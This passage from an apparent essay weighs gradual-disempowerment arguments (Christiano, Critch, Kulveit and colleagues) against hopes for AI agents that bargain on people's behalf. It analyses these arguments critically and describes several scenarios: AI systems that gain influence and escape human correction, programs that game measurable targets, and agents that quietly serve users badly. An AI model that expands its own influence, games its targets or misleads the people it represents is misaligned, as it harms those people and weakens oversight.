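He wrote that people could resist such systems by keeping them out of public decisions, or accommodate them by finding ways to keep up, such as human review. He doubted that either response would succeed without risking other things people value in public decisions.

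Danaher may set the standard too high. Few people can follow a central bank's forecasts, yet most accept the interest rates it sets. But other economists can check the forecasts and criticise them in public. If independent experts could do the same with an agency's software, its decisions would have a similar claim to legitimacy. Robodebt's averaging was simple enough for experts to check, and publishing the rule might have exposed the mistake much earlier. Experts might be unable to check a large learned model even if the agency published all of it.

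### Targets that are easy to count

Danaher's worry applies even when the results are good. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave a reason to expect bad results, arguing that machine learning will help people "get what we can measure", which is often only a rough substitute for what they want.

For example, a city wants less crime but can count only reported crimes. A program rewarded for lowering that count might prevent burglaries, or it might make reporting them so tedious that victims give up. Residents who talk to their neighbours will notice the difference, and the city can change the target. Noticing and correcting the problem gets harder if the surveys, the news and the advice to officials also come from programs with their own targets. Christiano thought the result could be a slow catastrophe, as people's reasoning became too weak to compete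 with such systems. He also described a sudden catastrophe, in which training produces systems that try to expand their own influence.

Misleading targets are an old and well-documented problem. Cigna's managers, for example, put a measurable saving ahead of their patients' experience. There is much less evidence that people lose the ability to correct such mistakes. Robodebt lasted about four years, which is far too long, but a court case stopped the income averaging.

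### Companies that trade mainly with each other

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes scenarios in which humanity dies out, although no single person or machine causes it and nobody has to choose a bad target. In one, companies automate their management to keep up with competitors, then find they can make deals faster with other automated companies. Mines, factories and transport firms end up trading mostly with each other, in what Critch calls a production web. The web can run without human workers or customers, so its companies no longer have a business reason to protect the water and farmland that people depend on.

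Critch uses the term "robust agent-agnostic process" for a process that continues in much the same way no matter which people or programs carry out its parts. If one mining company brings back human approval, its customers can switch to a faster competitor, and the web of companies keeps operating.

Some of the early steps already happen on a small scale. For example, suppliers' agents quote for freight on Keelvar at night. But the companies that buy freight there still depend, directly or indirectly, on human customers. An automated company also has shareholders, who would presumably object if it spent its profits on things of no use to them. People would lose influence in this way only if the owners had lost track of what their companies do, or could not change it without losing to competitors.

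### Why institutions need people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) ask why economies, governments and cultures serve people at all. Part of the answer is that people vote, go on strike and choose what to buy. But institutions also depend on people in ways that nobody has to organise. Someone in a rich country can easily buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want to earn money, and the customer has money to spend because an employer needs the customer's work. A government needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, and the clerks and soldiers can refuse orders.

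The table sets out their argument as premises and a conclusion. It lists the replacement of human work as a separate premise because the conclusion depends on it.

| Premise or conclusion | Evidence or forecast |
|---|---|
| Economies, governments and cultures now serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees this | Good historical evidence |
| They do so because people vote and choose, and also because they need people's work, spending and cooperation | Evidence for both causes, but not for how much each matters |
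| Competition will lead institutions to replace people with AI in most of this work | Evidence for some tasks, forecast for most |
| Institutions that need people less will serve them less well | Forecast, with oil-rich states as a partial comparison |
| AI will follow existing harmful incentives more effectively than people do | Evidence from some systems, forecast for whole institutions |
| A loss of influence in one area will cause losses in others | Past examples, but a forecast that the losses will outrun corrections |
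| Conclusion: people become unable to command resources or influence outcomes, perhaps permanently | Forecast |

Institutions' dependence on people is easy to document. Kulveit and his co-authors cite figures showing that about 60% of American GDP has gone to labour for over a century, and that consumer spending is around 70% of GDP. Showing that institutions treat people well because of this dependence is harder. South Korea and Taiwan invested in education under autocratic governments and later became democracies, but many other things changed there too.

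The closest comparison is with rentier states, which are funded largely by income such as oil revenue. They have less need to tax their citizens, and they can use the money to keep the army and the elite loyal. Kulveit and colleagues expect a similar effect if governments come to depend on taxes from AI companies. Norway doesn't fit this argument well, because it was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. Pensioners in many rich countries don't fit it well either, because they mostly don't work but receive a large share of public spending. However, they vote and have working children who expect to retire one day.

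In *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, a post from February 2025, Kulveit argues that society is aligned with people's interests mostly because people are useful. The evidence better supports the weaker claim that usefulness is part of the reason. If good laws and habits can last for generations after the need that produced them has gone, people would have far more time to respond.

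In the milder outcome the paper describes, people may grow richer while losing their say. Elections continue, for example, but politicians rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass, write those laws and explain existing ones. In the more extreme outcome, people can't afford land, energy or food because AI systems outbid them. The paper quotes Critch's personal estimate, from 2024, of a 50% chance that people gradually give up control in a way that leads to extinction. The evidence in the table is far from enough to support such a number.

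### How sensible choices add up to an unwanted result

Suppose 1,000 companies each pay $50,000 a year for people to check the contracts their agents make. When one company drops its checkers, the industry becomes slightly worse at spotting faults that affect everyone, which costs each of the 1,000 companies an average of $100 a year. That company saves $50,000 and loses $100, so it has a clear financial reason to drop them. But if all 1,000 companies do the same, each saves $50,000 and loses $100,000 (1,000 × $100).

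Competition makes it hard for a company to keep its checkers. Once most companies have passed on the savings through lower prices, one that still employs checkers has to match those prices while paying its staff. The hospital and the insurer that both bought software were in a similar position, but they could see who was costing them money. Here the harm from each decision is too small and widely spread for anyone to notice.

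Whether the companies end up worse off depends on the size of the shared loss. If each company's change cost the others $10 instead of $100, each company would lose $10,000 in total, and all of them would gain overall from dropping the checkers. Nobody has measured this loss for real industries, so competition alone doesn't show that many separate delegations are harmful overall.

Kulveit and his co-authors add that expectations can make the change harder to reverse. If a law firm thinks software will review contracts in five years, it may stop training junior lawyers now. Even if the software then works poorly, fewer people will know how to do the work. Attempts to help can also move the problem elsewhere. A government that taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income makes up for lost wages, but people then depend for their living on a government that no longer needs their taxes.

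### A noisy building site and forty households

The opposing case begins with the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that people can often settle a conflict by bargaining if bargaining is cheap enough. In an example from CORE Econ's *Unit 10 Market successes and failures*, fishermen pay plantation owners to grow fewer bananas, and both groups end up better off.

Suppose a contractor could save $12,000 by working through ten nights. Forty nearby households would lose sleep, and each would accept $200 to put up with it, or $8,000 in all. If the contractor pays each household $250, it keeps $2,000 of its saving and each household is $50 better off, for a combined gain of $4,000.

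A deal like this rarely happens, because someone would have to find the households, explain the plan, haggle and write forty agreements. Economists call these efforts transaction costs. At $150 per household, they would total $6,000, more than the deal is worth. The city is therefore likely to ban night work everywhere, or allow it everywhere and ignore the complaints. If agents could make the agreements for $1 each, the total would fall to $40.

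Coase's reasoning suggests that, with no transaction costs, the parties will reach the efficient result whoever holds the right at the start. Suppose night work saves the contractor only $6,000, less than the harm it does. If the households have a right to quiet, the contractor can't afford to buy it from them. If the contractor has a right to make noise, the households can pay $160 each, $6,400 in total, to stop the work. The nights are quiet in both cases, but the households pay for the quiet only when the contractor starts with the right.

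Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Coasean Singularity?* that AI agents could make new kinds of market possible by making searching, communicating and contracting much cheaper. In slides for a workshop on the paper, Horton, Shahidi and colleagues (2025) explain that many transaction costs are labour costs, which AI could reduce radically. As a counterexample, they cite Kurt Vonnegut's essay about going out to buy an envelope. Vonnegut enjoyed the errand, so an agent that saved him the trip would have made him worse off.

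The paper is more cautious than its title. It warns that agents could also overload markets with messages and make prices harder to understand, and it leaves the net effect on people's welfare to future research.

### A price for every street

Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, is much more hopeful in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, an essay he wrote in a personal capacity. In his main example, a child with asthma lives on a street that delivery trucks use. The family's agent asks a high price for diesel trucks to enter, and a truck's agent either pays the residents or chooses another route. If a neighbour in labour needs to reach the hospital quickly, the agents clear the road for her at no charge.

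Agents could also help people who are too scattered to organise. If a factory wanted to increase its emissions, the agents of 10,000 residents could form a coalition almost instantly and name one price for accepting the pollution. A billionaire who wanted to close a public beach for a party would have to make a public offer to everyone who would lose access.

Agents that negotiate for people would give them a say they mostly lack today. Tenants, for example, had little say when RealPage's software recommended their rents. But a say through an agent is of little use unless the agent knows what the person wants. Krier expects agents to find this out through long conversations and continuous learning. Anthropic's book-trading agents often misjudged their owners' taste after a short chat, and it is harder to judge what price someone would put on a child's health than which novels they would like.

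### When cheap bargaining still fails

A deal can still fail when transaction costs are low. In the building site example, all 40 households must agree before work can start. If two demand $3,000 each and the other 38 accept $200 each, the total is $13,600, which is more than the contractor saves. An agent can send such a demand more easily than a person can, but the household's reason for making it is the same.

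Krier's answer is a bargaining club in which each household privately enters the lowest payment it would accept, and software combines these amounts into one take-it-or-leave-it offer. He says honesty is the best strategy, because a household that asks for too much can make the deal fail but can't increase its own payment.

Households have a reason to exaggerate their minimums only under some pricing rules. If every household receives the highest minimum that anyone entered, a household that would accept $200 can enter $290 and raise everyone's payment to that amount. The contractor still saves $400, so the deal goes ahead. A household has no reason to exaggerate if its number can't affect the price, for instance when the contractor names an amount and the households only answer yes or no.

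Krier also suggests taxing people on the value they claim. If someone tries to block a development by claiming their home is worth $10 million, a 1% annual tax would cost them $100,000 a year. This would discourage bluffing, but it would also punish an elderly owner who doesn't want to move at any price.

Bargaining among three or more parties can also fail when some of them can always abandon an agreement for a better one. *The Coase Theorem and Ideal Exchanges* (2025) describes this problem, called the empty core. Suppose any two of three firms can earn $80 together, while all three can earn $100. If they split the $100 equally, any two get about $67 between them, so they would do better to leave and share $80. If those two take $40 each, the third can offer one of them $45 and keep $35. Whatever the agreement, two of the firms can do better by making another. Coase wrote that such examples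 had not changed his views, and they may be uncommon in practice. Where they occur, faster agents could break agreements faster, unless the parties commit to one for a fixed period.

People may also make bargaining difficult on purpose. Barry, Hatfield and Kominers show in *Coasean Keep-away* that transaction costs can be high even between a few parties who can easily talk to each other. For example, a contractor might prefer to be hard to reach to avoid hearing an offer it doesn't want to discuss.

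### Unequal money and unequal agents

Who starts with the right matters more when some people are poor. In the version where the contractor saves $6,000 and has the right to make noise, suppose half the households can afford to pay only $50 each. All forty together can offer at most 20 × $200 plus 20 × $50, or $5,000, so the noise continues. If the households had started with a right to quiet, the contractor would have had to offer them $8,000, more than the $6,000 it would save, and the nights would have been quiet. The result of free bargaining therefore depends on who holds the right, even though everyone's need for sleep is the same.

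Krier accepts this. He gives the example of a poor farmer who accepts a low price for the right to pollute because he needs cash. He thinks existing law should settle who starts with which rights, and democratic governments should change the law where necessary. This is a reasonable answer, but it means people still need political influence to get a fair bargain, and agents can't replace the influence that Kulveit and his co-authors expect people to lose.

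Better agents could give the rich another advantage, as a reader objected on the Cosmos Institute website, which published the essay. Krier had already argued in the essay that a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's, and suggested that governments provide basic agents or vouchers, much as they provide public defenders. The comparison with phones is encouraging, but the one with public defenders is less so because many of them have too many cases to prepare each one properly. In Anthropic's office market, there was a gap in agent quality even between two models from the same company.

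He also expects customers to abandon agents that serve them badly. But customers would first have to notice the bad service, and Anthropic's employees apparently found that hard. MIT IDE's *How AI agents for commerce could shape future markets* also points out that users can't see whether an agent has an incentive to promote sponsored products. Competition would work better if independent testers published the prices that different agents obtained for the same goods.

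Some friction is useful, as another of Krier's readers pointed out with the example of job applications. A city that received a million automated noise complaints might struggle to find the people who couldn't sleep, just as agencies struggled to find real opinions among millions of automated comments.

### What people should vote on

Bargaining and voting can produce opposite results because bargaining gives more weight to people who would pay more. If one wealthy resident would pay $10,000 to close a bar at ten o'clock and 30 neighbours would each pay $100 to keep it open until midnight, bargaining closes the bar at ten and a vote keeps it open. Either method might be acceptable for setting a bar's hours, but few people would accept bidding as a way to decide which children may attend a public school.

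Krier would keep some decisions out of the market. He proposes a separate kind of negotiation for community values, in which each person's agent has equal weight regardless of the person's wealth. The state would still enforce contracts and rights, and it would ban some things, such as making a dangerous pathogen, because nobody could pay enough to cover the harm.

Someone has to decide whether an issue should be settled by the market or by a vote, and the two sides will often disagree. In Krier's example, a developer who wants to put up an ugly building has to buy the homeowners' consent. The homeowners might reasonably say that the look of the street is a community value that should not be for sale. If the people who expect to win by paying could also choose the method, equal votes would give everyone else very little protection.

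### Whether all people lose power or only most

The online essay *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* makes the main objection to Kulveit and his co-authors. It argues that if machines do all the work, wages disappear, but the income still goes to the people who own the machines.

Suppose an economy of ten people has an income of $100, of which one owner gets $40 and nine workers get $60. After full automation, the income grows to $300 and the owner gets all of it. People as a group still receive the entire income. A 20% tax on the owner, divided among the nine former workers, would give them $60 in total, as much as they earned before. But without jobs they could not strike, so keeping the tax would depend on their votes and the owner's goodwill.

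The essay therefore argues that power will probably become concentrated among a few people and that everyone losing it is unlikely. A few dozen people control the leading states and AI companies, and they would have strong reason to cooperate if truthful AI advisers warned them that they were about to lose control. The essay gives a rough guess that everyone losing power while AI still does what its developers intend is a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI that does not. Handing decisions to reliable AI might also be good for people, since human decision-makers are often selfish or incompetent.

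Defenders of the argument reply that legally owning something is different from controlling it. British officials collect taxes in the name of a king who has almost no say in how the government spends them. Property also lasts only as long as a state protects it, and someone who loses all their savings is in much more danger if they can't earn a wage. *Gradual Disempowerment* cites an argument about English landowners, who began the industrial revolution with most of the wealth and still lost power to entrepreneurs. The royal example is weaker than it looks, because people noticed when kings lost their power. Charles I, for example, lost a civil war and was executed.

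This objection seriously weakens the prediction that all people will lose power, but it is much less reassuring for people without shares or public office. If a small group controls the companies and the state, most people no longer take part in decisions, even though humans remain in charge. The essay accepts that this could happen without anyone deliberately seizing power, as competition and markets slowly weaken everyone else.

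The essay also suggests that people can wait, because a gradual problem gives them time to understand it and respond. Slow problems do leave more time than sudden ones, but people may not use it. Robodebt ran for years even though officials had evidence against income averaging before it began. Waiting is also riskier if companies have stopped training the people who would take the work back.

### Whether people will fight back

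Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises gradual scenarios for describing a society that slides towards disaster without serious opposition. He argues that their feedback loops only make things worse, whereas real technologies also provoke resistance that slows or redirects them.

People react to what they expect as well as to what has happened. Jedlička gives the classic example of a healthy bank that fails because customers think it will fail and rush to withdraw their money. Similarly, a widespread belief that AI is about to take people's jobs could cause strikes, bans or political conflict before it takes many of them. He calls a sudden break of this kind a social singularity. It might protect people's influence or cause a crisis of its own.

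There is already some resistance to automated decisions. Renters sued RealPage, New York restricted rent-setting software, and California limited automated firing, but each response was slow and partial. Jedlička is also a little unfair to *Gradual Disempowerment*, which considers regulation and explains why companies would spend money fighting it. His criticism is strongest against the paper's conclusion, because a forecast that leaves out elections, strikes and lawsuits gives little indication of how likely the final outcome is.

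### What would tell the two views apart

A rise in the number of deals between agents would fit both views, since Kulveit and his co-authors list agents that faithfully represent people among their possible remedies. They propose tracking the share of GDP produced by AI, the amount AI systems spend without supervision, and the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes. These figures would show how much people have delegated, but a person can delegate a lot and still get what they want. The observations in the table would be more useful, because the two views imply different results for them.

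| What to observe | If people are losing influence | If cheap bargaining gives them more |
|---|---|---|
| Deals with residents, tenants and patients over matters now settled without them | Rare, or on terms the company sets | Common, on terms that reflect what people asked for |
| Companies that keep people in important decisions | Lose business to those that don't | Compete successfully |
| Results from free and expensive agents | Stay apart or move further apart | Move closer together |
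| Time needed to stop a harmful system | Grows as more systems depend on it | Shrinks as agents find and contest errors together |
| Rights and public services where wages fall as a share of income | Get worse | Hold up or improve |

Mixed results are quite likely. Agents might win people better phone contracts and compensation for noise while governments became harder to influence. Krier would then be right about small disputes, and Kulveit and his co-authors would be right about the institutions that set the rules for those disputes.

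A city could test the hopeful view fairly soon. It could choose 20 building sites at random, let agents negotiate night work at ten of them and apply the ordinary noise rules at the rest. It could then ask every household, including those with no agent or little money, how well it had slept, what it had received and whether it had understood the deal. Nobody can run a similar experiment on how much a government needs its citizens. The closest evidence will probably be whether governments still repair schools and answer complaints in the places where wages first shrink as a share of income.
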